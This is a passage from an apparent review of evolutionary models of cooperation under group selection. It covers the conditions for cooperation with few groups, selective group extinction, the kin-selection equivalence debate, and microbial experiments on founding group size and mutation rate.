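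| | Within the group | Among groups | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cooperator among defectors | −6.5w | +7w | +0.5w |
| One defector among cooperators | +7.5w | −7w | +0.5w |

Selection favours both types, since each takes over a population of the other more often than it would by chance alone. In this example, the two takeover probabilities are exactly equal.

The order of the stages explains this. Every newcomer must get through the early stages while it is rare, and most fail there, so those stages matter more than the later ones. A new cooperator starts among defectors, where its disadvantage is smallest, and a new defector starts among cooperators, where its advantage is greatest.

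A claim that selection "favours cooperation" in the sense of beating a neutral newcomer is therefore weaker than it sounds, since the same may be true of defection. To find out which state the population spends more time in, one has to compare the two chances with each other. For any payoffs, a cooperator has the better chance if

2(m − 2)(R − P) > n(T + P − R − S)

With the textbook payoffs, this means m − 2 must exceed three quarters of n, so a population divided into groups of eight needs at least nine groups.

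Traulsen and colleagues also consider two extremes. If there are far more groups than members per group, the outcome depends only on whether R is larger than P, as it is in every Prisoner's Dilemma, and interactions inside mixed groups have no effect. If groups are few and very large, the outcome depends on whether R + S exceeds T + P, as in a single mixed population, and this is never true in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

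### Selection of any strength

The 2006 paper assumes weak selection for convenience, but its formula can give negative fitness when selection is stronger. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 0.5, for example, raising w to 1 gives a lone cooperator a fitness of −0.5, and a rate of reproduction can't be negative. The 2008 paper avoids this by defining fitness as e raised to the power w × payoff. Fitness is then always positive, w can take any positive value, and for small w the results are the same as before.

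The exponential has a second advantage. The odds at each stage depend only on the difference between the two payoffs, and multiplying odds amounts to adding differences. For the donation game, the ratio of the cooperator's chance to the defector's is exactly

exp{w[(b − c)(m − 2) − cn]}

This is larger than 1 under the same condition as before, b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), but the condition now applies at any intensity of selection. Stronger selection increases the favored type's advantage but doesn't change which type is favored.

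The comparison with a neutral newcomer fails under strong selection. Take ten groups of ten with b = 5, c = 0.5 and w = 1. A neutral newcomer takes over the population one time in a hundred. A cooperator does so about one time in 21,000, because it hardly ever takes over its own group. By the 2006 standard, selection therefore opposes cooperation here. But a defector among cooperators has less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of taking over the population. It easily takes over its own group, but that group then almost never spreads, because its members are so much less fit than those of the other groups. If new cooperators and defectors keep appearing, the population will be cooperative nearly all the time.

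Traulsen and colleagues point out that when selection is strong, many new mutants have to appear before one of either type succeeds. A population of only defectors could stay that way while thousands of cooperator mutants appear and fail, and the condition doesn't show how many years or generations that would take. The result also still depends on groups splitting rarely and on the exponential fitness function. Traulsen and colleagues argue that the choice of fitness function usually changes the speed of the process and not its outcome, and that the linear version is no better justified. Both points are reasonable, but the threshold still depends on how payoffs turn into offspring.

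The 2008 paper also answers critics who had argued that the model describes selection among relatives, a dispute that went on for years.

### Groups that die because they do badly

In the 2006 model, success determines which group splits but not which group disappears, so a flourishing group of cooperators is as likely to vanish as a failing group of defectors. Böttcher and Nagler (2016), in *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction*, considered this unrealistic for wars, famines and other events that threaten a whole group. They kept the rest of the model but made a group's chance of elimination inversely proportional to its members' average fitness.

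Cooperative groups now have an advantage twice over, once when a group splits and again when one has to go. Under weak selection this doubles the term (b − c)(m − 1) in the derivation, and without migration the condition becomes

b/c > 1 + n/(2m − 3)

For groups of ten, the threshold falls from 11 to 4.3 with three groups, from 6 to 3 with four, and from 2.25 to 1.6 with ten. Selection can now favor cooperation with only two groups, but the ratio must exceed 11. Böttcher and Nagler checked the formula with simulations at w = 0.1 and q = 0.001, starting from an even mixture and looking for the ratio at which each type took over equally often. The results closely matched the formula.

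They summarise the effect as a reduction of 50 to 80% in the critical ratio, depending on the circumstances. That is a fair description for large groups, where n/m dominates the ratio and roughly doubling the denominator roughly halves it, but not for small groups in large numbers. The formula gives a reduction of 29% for ten groups of ten, and less than 5% for a hundred groups of ten, where the ratio was already close to 1 and cannot fall below it. The gain in group size is steadier, as selective extinction always allows groups at least twice as large for the same benefit and cost.

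The effect on the threshold is greatest when there are few groups. Böttcher and Nagler explain that if only one group in a hundred is cooperative, a randomly eliminated group will almost certainly be a group of defectors. With three groups, random elimination removes the only cooperative one a third of the time, so protecting it from random elimination matters much more.

Selective extinction makes cooperation less vulnerable to migration too. When n and m are both large, the condition is

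b/c > 1 + (z + n/m)/2

so each migrant raises the threshold by only half as much. The limit for ten groups of ten at a ratio of 10 goes up from 5.7 migrants per group lifetime to about 13.

The effect of extinction on cooperation also depends on who resettles the empty site. In both of these models, half of a successful group takes it over, and the newcomers are alike because the members of their parent group were. *The role of selective extinction in promoting cooperation in a many demes model* (Kroumi, 2025) studies a population of many groups in which migrants from a common pool resettle the site. A group dies out with a baseline probability plus an amount that rises with its share of defectors. In this model, extinction that is equally likely for all groups suppresses cooperation, while extinction that is more likely for groups with more defectors can promote it. This is probably for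 the same reason as Leigh's condition on founders, since each random extinction replaces a distinctive group with an average one. The effect of extinction also depends on how T − R compares with P − S, the same two differences that let both types beat a neutral newcomer in the textbook example.

### Separate strengths for the two levels

Doubling the group-level term is one case of something more general. Nothing requires groups to respond to payoffs exactly as strongly as individuals do. An appendix to *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) gives the two levels separate intensities of selection and asks how large the ratio between them must be. If W is the intensity among groups divided by the intensity within them, the condition for the model of 2006 becomes

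W(m − 1)(b − c) > b + cn − c

Setting W = 1 gives Traulsen and Nowak's condition, and W = 2 gives that of Böttcher and Nagler. Values between 1 and 2 would describe groups whose survival depends only loosely on their success. If groups split mostly by chance, W is below 1 and cooperation is harder than the 2006 rule implies. For two groups the condition reduces to (W − 1)(b − c) > cn, so a sufficiently large benefit can favor cooperation only if selection among groups is stronger than selection within them.

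*Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* differs from the earlier papers in one further assumption. Individuals also interact with themselves, so a cooperator receives a share of the benefit it produces, as under the rule 1 + 5x in the example of two groups of ten. The payoff difference within a group is then just c, and the ratio has to satisfy

W > (n − 1)c / ((m − 1)(b − c))

The appendix prints m − 2 in the denominator, but the product from which the formula comes has m − 1 factors, one for each stage of competition among groups. For groups of ten with b = 5 and c = 0.5, the required ratios are:

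| Number of groups m | W needed if the giver gets nothing back | W needed if the giver shares in the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.11 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

A cooperator that receives one tenth of the benefit it provides, which here covers its cost, needs only half as much from group competition. When selection is equally intense at both levels, the condition for a giver that shares in the benefit is b/c > 1 + (n − 1)/(m − 1), which two groups of ten meet whenever b/c exceeds 10. So the finding that two groups never suffice depends on three assumptions together: splitting is rare, group selection is no stronger than individual selection, and the cooperator receives none of the benefit it provides.

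## 2007 to 2014: is the rule about groups or about relatives?

At the end of their 2006 paper, Traulsen and Nowak doubted that the usual methods of kin selection, the theory of help among relatives, were suited to finite populations. They said it would be interesting to see someone use those methods to derive the paper's results. Nowak also described group selection as a different process from kin selection. Within a year, Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, used kin selection theory to derive exactly the same condition as Traulsen and Nowak. They argued that the two names refer to one process.

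### Hamilton's rule and relatedness

A gene that makes its carrier help others can spread if those others often carry it too. Hamilton turned this idea into a rule in 1964. Selection favors helping when

rb > c

Here b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper and r is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half and first cousins one eighth. These values explain the joke attributed to Haldane, retold in *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015), that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins. With b = 5 and c = 0.5, r has to exceed 0.1, so selection favours helping a first cousin but not a second cousin (1/32).

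Relatedness is always relative to the rest of the population. Lion, Jansen and Day (2011), in *Evolution in structured populations*, write it as

r = (y − x̄)/(1 − x̄)

where x̄ is the cooperators' share of the whole population and y is the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates. If half the population cooperates but three quarters of cooperators' partners do, r is 0.5. Common ancestry is the usual reason why y exceeds x̄, but the formula works for any other reason too.

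Theorists usually apply the rule by adding an individual's effect on its own reproduction to its effects on the reproduction of others, weighting the latter by relatedness. Hamilton called the sum inclusive fitness.

### The 2006 condition in terms of relatives

Lehmann and colleagues kept all the assumptions of the 2006 model. When selection is weak, its effect on a cooperator's chance of taking over the population is the sum of two parts. The part for the cooperator's own group includes only the effect of helping on the helper's own success, which is negative. The part for competition among groups also includes the effect of the group's average behaviour, weighted by relatedness. The sum is positive exactly when the full 2006 condition holds, including its terms for few groups and for migration.

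Relatedness in the second part always equals one, because each group becomes uniform before it splits or exchanges migrants. All its members therefore descend from a single ancestor. A cooperator's group-mates are all cooperators, so y = 1 and r = 1, however common cooperators are elsewhere. Hamilton's rule then reduces to b > c. The rest of the threshold comes from how hard it is for a cooperator to take over its own group.

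### When groups stay mixed

In the second model of Lehmann and colleagues, groups have no time to become uniform. There are m groups of n members. All adults breed at once and die, and the young of each group form daughter groups, more of them if the group was more fertile. The daughter groups compete for the m places, and each new adult then moves to a random group with probability v. Relatedness within a group is now approximately

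R ≈ 1 − (n − 1)(1/m + 2v)

Migration counts twice because either member of a pair may have just arrived. *The coevolution of cooperation and dispersal in social groups* calculates R from two group members drawn at random with replacement. They are the same individual with probability 1/n. Otherwise they share ancestry only if neither has moved, so the next value of R is 1/n + (1 − 1/n)(1 − v)²R. At low migration, R settles at about 1 − 2(n − 1)v, which is the formula above without the term for group number.

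With groups of ten and 1% migration, R is 0.73 for 100 groups but only 0.37 for 20. It is lower because members of different groups are more alike, not because members of the same group are less alike. When there are few groups, any two of them probably share a recent parent group, so being in the same group is a weaker sign of shared ancestry.

The condition for cooperation in this model is

b/c > 1 + n/m + 2nv

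The rule b/c > 1 + n/m + 2nv has the same form as the 2006 rule, with 2nv in place of z as the effective number of migrants. For very many groups, it reduces to b/c > 1 + 2nv, the form that Kimura's condition takes in the donation game. The full rule also follows from Hamilton's rule. R counts an individual as one of its own group-mates, but in the donation game help goes only to others, so Hamilton's rule needs relatedness to the others. This is about 1 − n(1/m + 2v), and b/c must exceed its reciprocal, which is about 1 + n/m + 2nv when n/m and 2nv are small.

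The approximation works only when there are many groups and little migration. For five groups of ten, it gives R = −0.8 even without migration. That value is impossible because R includes each individual's perfect similarity to itself.

Without migration, tracing ancestors back gives the exact value. If mutations are rare, the chance that two individuals differ is proportional to the time since their last common ancestor. Two group-mates have the same parent with probability 1/n, so they go back n generations on average. Members of different groups go back m generations to a shared parent group and then n − 1 more. The average over all pairs in the population, counting each individual paired with itself, is m + n − 2. The relatedness between group-mates is therefore

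r = 1 − n/(m + n − 2) = (m − 2)/(m + n − 2)

For groups of ten this gives:

| Number of groups m | Relatedness r between group-mates | Required b/c, equal to 1/r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | no benefit is enough |
| 3 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1.10 |

These thresholds are the same as those of the full 2006 condition, because 1/r equals 1 + n/(m − 2), even though the life cycle is quite different. They also suggest another explanation for why two groups are never enough. With two groups, an individual's group-mates are no more closely related to it than the average member of the population, so helping them gives the gene no advantage.

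### Whose places the extra offspring take

Even when group members are closely related, selection may not favor helping. Suppose each group has ten places and its own young compete for them. Help can double the number of young, but there are still only ten places, so the extra young take them from relatives. Lehmann and colleagues cite earlier results showing that this competition completely cancels the benefit of greater fertility when generations do not overlap. Helping can still evolve when they do.

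In both of Lehmann and colleagues' models, cooperation can evolve because whole groups compete. A successful group's extra offspring form a new group that replaces one chosen at random, so they mostly displace strangers. Lehmann and colleagues expect their condition to hold for many other life cycles, as long as competition is random and occurs only between groups. The condition therefore does not cover some later models, in which groups compete mainly with their neighbours.

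The most useful thing the kin selection analysis adds to the 2006 result is probably its account of competition between relatives. Keeping individuals near home raises relatedness, which seems good for cooperation, but Lion and colleagues point out that it can also make relatives compete for the same resources. A model that treats relatedness as an adjustable parameter can miss this competition.

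### A dispute over words and a dispute over mathematics

Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of "kin selection". For Lehmann and colleagues, it operates whenever interacting individuals share a more recent common ancestor than individuals drawn from the whole population, as group-mates in the 2006 model do. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, reserve the term for behaviour that depends on recognising kin. Cooperators in the 2006 model help everyone in their group without recognising kin, so by that definition the model contains no kin selection. Hamilton was less strict about terminology. In a passage included in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013), he preferred to speak of group selection wherever there are clearly groups, and to mention kin as a qualification.

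Van Veelen, Luo and Simon (2014), in *A simple model of group selection that cannot be analyzed with inclusive fitness*, made a mathematical objection. They accept that theorists can translate some interesting classes of group-selection models into inclusive fitness, but give two reasons why this fails in general:

- In their set of models, inclusive fitness always predicts correctly only if the definition of relatedness changes continuously with the model's parameters. There is then a different definition for every parameter value, and the word no longer means anything.
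- A partial differential equation gives the whole course of evolution in their model. They show that inclusive fitness cannot.

### Payoffs that do not add up

Van Veelen's other papers concentrate on a related problem, which arises when the effect of cooperating depends on how many others cooperate. Suppose that in a two-player game, a cooperator loses 1 to give its partner 2, and if both cooperate, each gets another 0.8. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting yields 2 instead of 1.8 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Let relatedness be one quarter. With b = 2 and c = 1, Hamilton's rule requires 0.25 × 2 > 1, which is false, so cooperation should always decline. But cooperators increase once they make up more than half the population, because they then get the extra 0.8 often enough to do better than defectors.

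Defenders of the rule have a good answer to this. Birch and Okasha distinguish a special version of the rule, in which b and c are the payoffs of a particular game, from a general one, in which they are regression coefficients. The general b measures how an individual's success varies with its partner's behaviour across the whole population, holding its own behaviour fixed, and the general c measures how much success falls with its own cooperation, holding its partner's behaviour fixed. In this game they are:

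| Cooperators' share | General b | General c | rb | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.21 | 0.79 | 0.55 | decline |
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | hold steady |
| 90% | 2.59 | 0.41 | 0.65 | increase |

The general version of Hamilton's rule holds whatever the payoffs. In 2010 Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", and 137 researchers signed a reply. Birch and Okasha conclude that the critics and defenders were both correct, but about different versions of the rule. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, add that the critics unfairly compare a narrow theory of kin selection with a general theory of group selection.

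The strongest argument for equivalence is simpler, and Lion and colleagues state it well. Selection has four components: the effects of an individual's own behaviour and of its neighbours' behaviour, each within groups and among them. The two methods merely add the four in a different order. The earlier example of two groups of ten, with 8 and 2 cooperators, gives these values:

| | Own cost | Help within the group | Sum |
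|---|---|---|---|
| Within groups | −0.080 | 0 | −0.080 |
| Among groups | −0.045 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Sum | −0.125 | 0.450 | 0.325 |

The sums on the right are the two terms of the Price equation, and those at the bottom are the cost and the relatedness-weighted benefit. The total is 0.325 either way.

### Van Veelen's restatement

Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, calls himself "a group selection agnostic, but a math believer". He accepts that Hamilton's rule predicts the direction of selection correctly in linear models, where the effect of one individual's cooperation does not depend on how many others cooperate. For other models, he argues that b and c in the general version are worked out backwards to make the rule true. He also separates kin selection, which is a process, from Hamilton's rule, which may or may not describe that process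 correctly. The rule can fail among relatives when payoffs are non-linear and hold among non-relatives when they are linear.

The distinction matters for cultural evolution. Two people who learned a norm from the same source share it by descent, much as relatives share a gene. But people who already hold similar norms and seek each other out have no such common source, so van Veelen sees no analogy with kin selection in that case.

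In a later paper, *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), van Veelen concedes that the regression version always gets the direction right but denies that this makes it special. Even a rule that leaves out all social effects does so if regression supplies its coefficients. What he asks for is a rule whose benefits and costs stay constant as the population changes. For the game above, that rule is

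2r + 0.8r′ > 1

where r is one quarter and r′ is the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates. The payoffs now stay fixed, and only r′ changes as cooperation spreads. This seems the better way to present such a case, because it shows why cooperation needs a head start. The general version gives the same answer but hides the reason in a benefit and a cost that keep moving.

### Where the predictions differ

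None of this affects the 2006 threshold. The donation game is linear, and both methods give the same condition for any number of groups, so the argument about that model is over how to explain the result. With non-linear payoffs, the methods' predictions differ if one puts the raw payoffs into Hamilton's rule, but they agree on the direction of selection if one uses the general version of the rule.

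The objection about time is harder to answer. In *Hamilton's Rule in Multi-level Selection Models*, Simon, Fletcher and Doebeli (2012) modified the rule so that it correctly predicts the direction of selection in their two-level model, but found that even the modified rules do not predict long-term outcomes. In the example of two groups of ten, the rule correctly predicts that the cooperators' share will rise at first, but not that it will later fall if the groups stay apart. One could reapply the rule each generation, but that requires knowing the new relatedness, which means tracking the groups.

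The Price equation has the same weakness, so this does not simply favor group selection over kin selection. Some modelers still find an account in terms of groups easier to follow. *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (2019) models groups that exchange no members. It expresses confidence that an equivalent account in terms of relatedness exists, but describes that account as very intricate, even under weak selection.

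One must follow the whole distribution of groups through time to predict the share at which cooperators and defectors will settle, or how that share depends on the initial mix of groups.

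## 2009 to 2026: group size in the laboratory and under recurring mutation

Simpson's paradox, in which cooperators' share falls within every group but rises in the whole population, is easy to produce in theory. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced it with living bacteria. They engineered two strains of *Escherichia coli* that are identical except that one, the producers, makes a small signalling molecule and a fluorescent marker for counting them. The molecule passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol in both strains. When the antibiotic is present, all the cells benefit from the molecule, but only producers use resources to make it.

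The researchers mixed the strains in proportions from 0 to 100% producers and let each mixture grow in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster within the mixtures, but mixtures with more producers reached larger populations. The correlation between a mixture's initial share of producers and its final size was 0.988. When the researchers pooled the ten mixed cultures, the producers' overall share had risen by 10.5 percentage points on average, about as much as in the example of two groups of ten.

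The researchers chose the differences between groups in that experiment but left them to chance in the next. They heavily diluted an even mixture, distributed it among 288 wells, and compared means of 2.4, 4.8, 9.6, 19.2 and 200 founding cells per well. Producers gained overall only when the mean was small enough. These gains accumulated over repeated rounds. Chuang and colleagues started with 10% producers, pooled the cells and diluted them again to two or three founders per well after each round, and reached more than 95% producers in five rounds. Each dilution renewed the differences between groups, which did not happen with the two groups of ten.

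The result depends on when growth stops. When the cultures grew until they could grow no further, those that started with 20% and 80% producers ended up at similar sizes, and the producers' overall gain disappeared. It is also unclear how common the effect is outside such designed systems. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* cites a study that looked for the effect in small colonies of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, examined where they grew, and found no evidence of it.

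### Founding size and full size

In the 2006 model, n determines both how large a group gets and how many members a new group starts with, because a group that outgrows n splits roughly in half. In the wells, these two sizes are separate and affect cooperation differently.

Founding size determines how much groups differ. With n₀ founders drawn at random, 1/n₀ of the variance lies among groups, which is a third for three founders and half a percent for 200.

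The larger a group's full size, the longer defectors have to exploit those differences. Suppose a group starts half cooperators and half defectors, and cooperators grow 5% more slowly. Growing from three founders to 750 cells takes about eight doublings and leaves cooperators at 43% of the group. Growing to 750 million takes about 28 doublings and leaves them at 27%. More cell divisions also produce more mutations. If one division in a million turns a cooperator into a defector, a group of cooperators that grows to 750 cells will rarely contain a new defector, but one that grows to 750 million will produce hundreds.

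Becker, Wienand and colleagues (2018), in *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity*, studied growing groups of the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*. Producers secrete the iron-capturing molecule pyoverdine and grow 3 to 10% more slowly than non-producers. The groups started with 1,000 to 10,000 cells, in randomly varied mixtures of the two types, and expanded to between one million and ten million. The producers' overall share rose at first and then fell. Groups with many producers start growing sooner, but pyoverdine is stable and accumulates, and above about one micromolar more of it doesn't speed up growth. Once groups with few producers reach that level too, producers no longer give their group an advantage but still grow more slowly than non-producers.

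Small founding groups also favor cooperation when defectors arise by mutation. *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms* (2007) reported an experiment in which defectors that evolved from cooperative bacteria were more common when more cells passed from one round of growth to the next. A larger sample is more likely to carry over newly arisen defectors.

### How small is too small?

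Laurent, Peliti and Lacoste (2019), in *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection*, treat founding size and full size as separate parameters. Their cooperators are molecules that copy themselves and others, and their defectors are parasites that others must copy. Random samples from a common pool found each compartment, the molecules multiply, and the contents return to the pool. If parasites multiply much faster than replicators and compartments hold many molecules, their equation for the replicators' share x simplifies to

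next x = e^(−n₀(1 − x))

where n₀ is now the average number of founders. The right-hand side is the chance that a compartment receives no parasites. With an average of two founders, the replicators' share settles at 20%. With three it settles at 6%, and with ten at about one in 22,000. With fewer than one founder on average, the parasites disappear. Full size drops out of the equation because, as in the haystack model, a single defector ruins its group completely.

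Very small founding groups are less helpful if cooperators need a partner. In *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities* (2021), van Tatenhove-Pel, de Groot and colleagues used three strains of the dairy bacterium *Lactococcus lactis*. One cooperator feeds on lactose and releases glucose. The other feeds on glucose and breaks down the milk protein casein into peptides. Each needs what the other provides. The third strain, a defector, uses lactose, glucose and peptides but provides nothing. The cells grew for 20 hours in droplets suspended in oil, each with room for about 750 cells. The researchers then pooled the cells and distributed them over new droplets.

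When defectors could not grow without cooperators, both cooperators increased with a mean of only 0.15 founders per droplet. In an undivided suspension with about ten million founders, defectors outcompeted the cooperators. The researchers then added enough amino acids for the defector and the glucose-releasing cooperator to reach 10% of full size on their own. With this addition, the peptide-releasing cooperator declined with 0.15 founders per droplet but increased with two.

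A simplified calculation explains the reversal. Suppose that a quarter of the cells are glucose releasers, a quarter are peptide releasers and half are defectors. A droplet with both kinds of cooperator fills up to 750 cells, shared equally among the founders' descendants. In any other droplet, glucose releasers and defectors share 75 places and peptide releasers do not grow. The average numbers of descendants per founding cell are then:

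| Mean founders per droplet | Peptide-releasing cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 13 | 71 |
| 2 | 89 | 62 |
| 10 | 67 | 61 |

With an average of 0.15 founders per droplet, only 4% of peptide releasers share a droplet with a glucose releaser, while almost every defector has its 75 places to itself. With two founders, 39% of peptide releasers have the partner they need, but only 15% of defectors have both of the cooperators they need to exploit. With ten founders, nearly every droplet contains both cooperators, and the defector's faster growth within a droplet easily reverses the peptide releaser's small remaining lead. The 4,000 simulations of van Tatenhove-Pel and colleagues, which varied costs and benefits, likewise favoured cooperators most with one or two founders.

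Groups that reproduce by splitting face a similar limit. *The generality of transient compartmentalization and its associated error thresholds* (2019) notes that very small compartments often lose their replicators by chance and die out. Compartments must also stay separate long enough. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) reports that RNA that had lasted more than 240 generations in earlier droplet experiments often went extinct in a flow reactor.

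### Group size against mutation rate

Mutation can keep producing defectors even in a population where every group started out cooperative. How much smaller must groups be if mutation is more frequent? Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2020), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, studied groups that split at random when they exceed n members and exchange no migrants. With a mutation rate of u per generation, they found that selection among groups and selection within them balance when

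n × u^α = constant

Larger groups and more frequent mutation both favour defectors. The exponent α determines how large a change in one offsets a given change in the other, and it depends on the strength of selection and on whether altruism is a matter of degree.

The explanation starts from the Price equation. Under weak selection, the average level of altruism changes in each generation by

C × (variance among groups) − s × (variance within groups)

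where C and s are the strengths of selection among and within groups, as in Kimura's condition. The two levels balance when the ratio of the variance among groups to the variance within them equals s/C. To find α, one has to know how n and u affect that ratio.

First suppose altruism is a graded trait, such as the amount of an enzyme a cell secretes, and a mutation is equally likely to raise or lower it. Each generation, mutation adds an amount a to the variance within every group. In a group of g members, drift removes a fraction 1/g of the variance within the group and turns it into differences among groups. The variance within groups therefore grows until it reaches ga, when drift removes as much as mutation adds.

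The variance among groups then gains a per generation, whatever the group size, because larger groups contain more variance but drift converts a smaller fraction of it. If selection is extremely weak, the only loss is through drift in the whole population of N individuals, and the total variance builds up to Na. The ratio of the variance among groups to the variance within them is then

(Na − ga) / ga = N/g − 1

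This is the number of groups minus one. The mutation rate cancels out because it increases both variances equally, so α is zero. With ten groups of equal size, selection among groups prevails unless selection within them is more than nine times as strong.

Somewhat stronger selection changes the exponent. Selection among groups favours the most altruistic groups but can't create more altruistic ones, so the groups cluster near the existing maximum. Takeuchi and colleagues assumed that this removes variance among groups in proportion to the 3/2 power of that variance, which their simulations supported for weak selection. The variance among groups then grows only as u^(2/3), while the variance within them still grows as n × u. The ratio of among-group to within-group variance is therefore proportional to 1/(n × u^(1/3)), so α is one third.

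Now suppose that altruism is a yes-or-no trait, and that mutation switches an individual from one type to the other with probability u. These mutations push every group towards an even mixture. A group of pure altruists can only acquire defectors, and a group of pure defectors can only acquire altruists. Mutation therefore makes groups more alike while increasing the variance inside them. In each generation, it reduces a group's distance from an even mixture by a fraction 2u, and so the variance among groups by about 4u. Drift turns a fraction 1/g of the variance within groups back into differences among them. The two flows are equal when

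variance within groups / variance among groups = 4gu

At the balance point this ratio equals C/s, so gu must be C/(4s). Since g is proportional to n, α is one. Kimura's condition has the same form, with migration instead of mutation making groups alike. In the simulations of Takeuchi and colleagues, the typical group was about 45% of its maximum size when selection was very weak. With that figure, if selection is equally strong at both levels, the balance point is a maximum size of about 560 for a mutation rate of 0.1% and about 56 for 1%.

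As selection gets stronger, α rises from zero for a graded trait and falls from one for a yes-or-no trait. Earlier simulations of protocells, simple compartments of replicating molecules, had given values of about one half. Suppose that the two levels balance at n = 1,000 and u = 10⁻⁴, so that with α = 1/2 the constant is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If groups double in size to 2,000, the square root of u has to fall to 0.005, and u itself to a quarter of its former value. Other exponents give very different trade-offs from the same starting point:

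| Exponent α | u needed if n doubles to 2,000 | n allowed if u rises to 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 316 |
| 1/3 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 464 |
| 0 | no reduction is enough | 1,000 |

A high mutation rate therefore seriously threatens all-or-nothing altruism, but matters little to weakly selected altruism that varies by small degrees. However, the law describes only the short-term direction of change, and the calculation of α fails when selection is strong. Under strong selection, groups go through cycles in which defectors spread, the group shrinks to a few members, and very occasionally chance leaves mostly altruists, who restore it. Takeuchi and colleagues suggest testing the law in evolution experiments, which would have to vary group size and mutation rate independently.

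### Many types instead of two

In *Multilevel selection in multitype populations*, de Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen (2026) had microbes in animal hosts in mind when they extended the 2006 model from two types to a thousand. They drew each type's payoff against every other type at random. In one birth event in ten, an immigrant from a pool of all types arrived instead of a newborn, so no type was lost for good.

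With so many types, "cooperator" is no longer a useful label, because a type may help one neighbour and exploit another. De Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen instead classified each pair of types by what would happen if only those two competed. Under dominance, the same type always wins, as defectors do in the donation game. Under coexistence, each type does better when it is rare, so both persist. Under bistability, each does better when it is common, so whichever starts with the larger share tends to win. They then measured how often each kind of pair occurred within a group.

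When groups had at most 20 members, adding groups made bistable pairs more common and coexisting pairs less common, though the effect levelled off after a few groups had been added. With six groups, bistable pairs became more common as groups grew to an intermediate size and less common as they grew further.

Both effects involve the payoff that a type earns among its own kind. The 2006 model predicts that this payoff alone decides the outcome when there are far more groups than members per group. In the new simulations, types with a high payoff among their own kind became the most abundant, and more so when there were more groups. These types also tend to form bistable pairs with others. Chance disrupts this pattern in very small groups, because a single immigrant immediately makes up a large share of its group. In large groups, abundance depends less on this payoff.

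This doesn't contradict the rule b/c > 1 + n/m, because the simulations measured how often each kind of interaction occurred, not the share of cooperators. But it is a reason not to assume that smaller groups always strengthen the effects of group structure. All the simulations used the same random set of payoffs, though that set covered a thousand types and so contained a wide range of interactions.

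### When cheaters help cooperators

The 2006 model and its extension keep the number of groups fixed, so the population can never die out. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* lets the number of groups vary from zero to a set maximum. Groups split when they reach n members, and groups with more cooperators are less likely to die out. Defectors reproduce up to four times as fast as cooperators.

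The surprising result depends on how groups die. In each time step, some group dies with a fixed probability μ, however many groups there are. Cooperation affects only which group it is. With m similar groups, each has a risk of μ/m, so every additional group makes all the others safer. A population grows on average if its initial number of groups exceeds roughly

2μn²H / ((n − 1)f)

where f is how fast its members reproduce relative to cooperators, and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/(n − 1). With groups of ten and μ = 0.7, cooperators on their own need about 44 groups, while defectors that reproduce four times as fast need only 11. If the population starts with 20 groups, cooperators alone will probably die out. Defectors can increase the number of groups until cooperators are safe. Once the population reaches its maximum number of groups, cooperative groups survive more often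 and displace the others.

Cooperators still need defectors even when cooperation is stronger. Suppose the population starts with ten groups of each type, and cooperation reduces a group's risk of being the one that dies by 80%. Defector groups then suffer more of the deaths and must reproduce about 3.7 times as fast as cooperators to keep growing. If they reproduce more slowly, they disappear before the population is large enough, and the cooperators die out after them.

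Cooperators can also replace defectors and then die out. With groups of 20 and μ = 0.5, cooperators need about 75 groups to sustain themselves, while fast defectors need about 19. If the environment has room for only 45 groups, defectors can fill it, but the cooperators that replace them cannot maintain the population.

When the paper instead lets cooperation reduce the total number of group deaths, cooperators no longer depend on defectors. Their dependence therefore comes from the assumption that cooperation only shifts a fixed number of deaths onto other groups. That assumption suits a predator that takes a fixed number of victims, but not a shared good that protects one group without exposing others.

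A fixed number of deaths is an extreme case, and the paper also simulates a bacterial biofilm in which only cells at the surface die, so a smaller fraction is exposed as the biofilm grows. Cooperators make a sticky material that holds their neighbours together, but they divide at a fifth of the normal rate. A single defector established a new biofilm in 72 of 100 trials, and a single cooperator in only 19. But when one cell in an established biofilm of defectors mutated into a cooperator, its descendants took over in 99 of 100 trials. Defectors help cooperation here by building up the population, whereas in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* they help by making it collapse into small groups that differ from one another.

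## 2010 to 2022: thresholds with very many large groups

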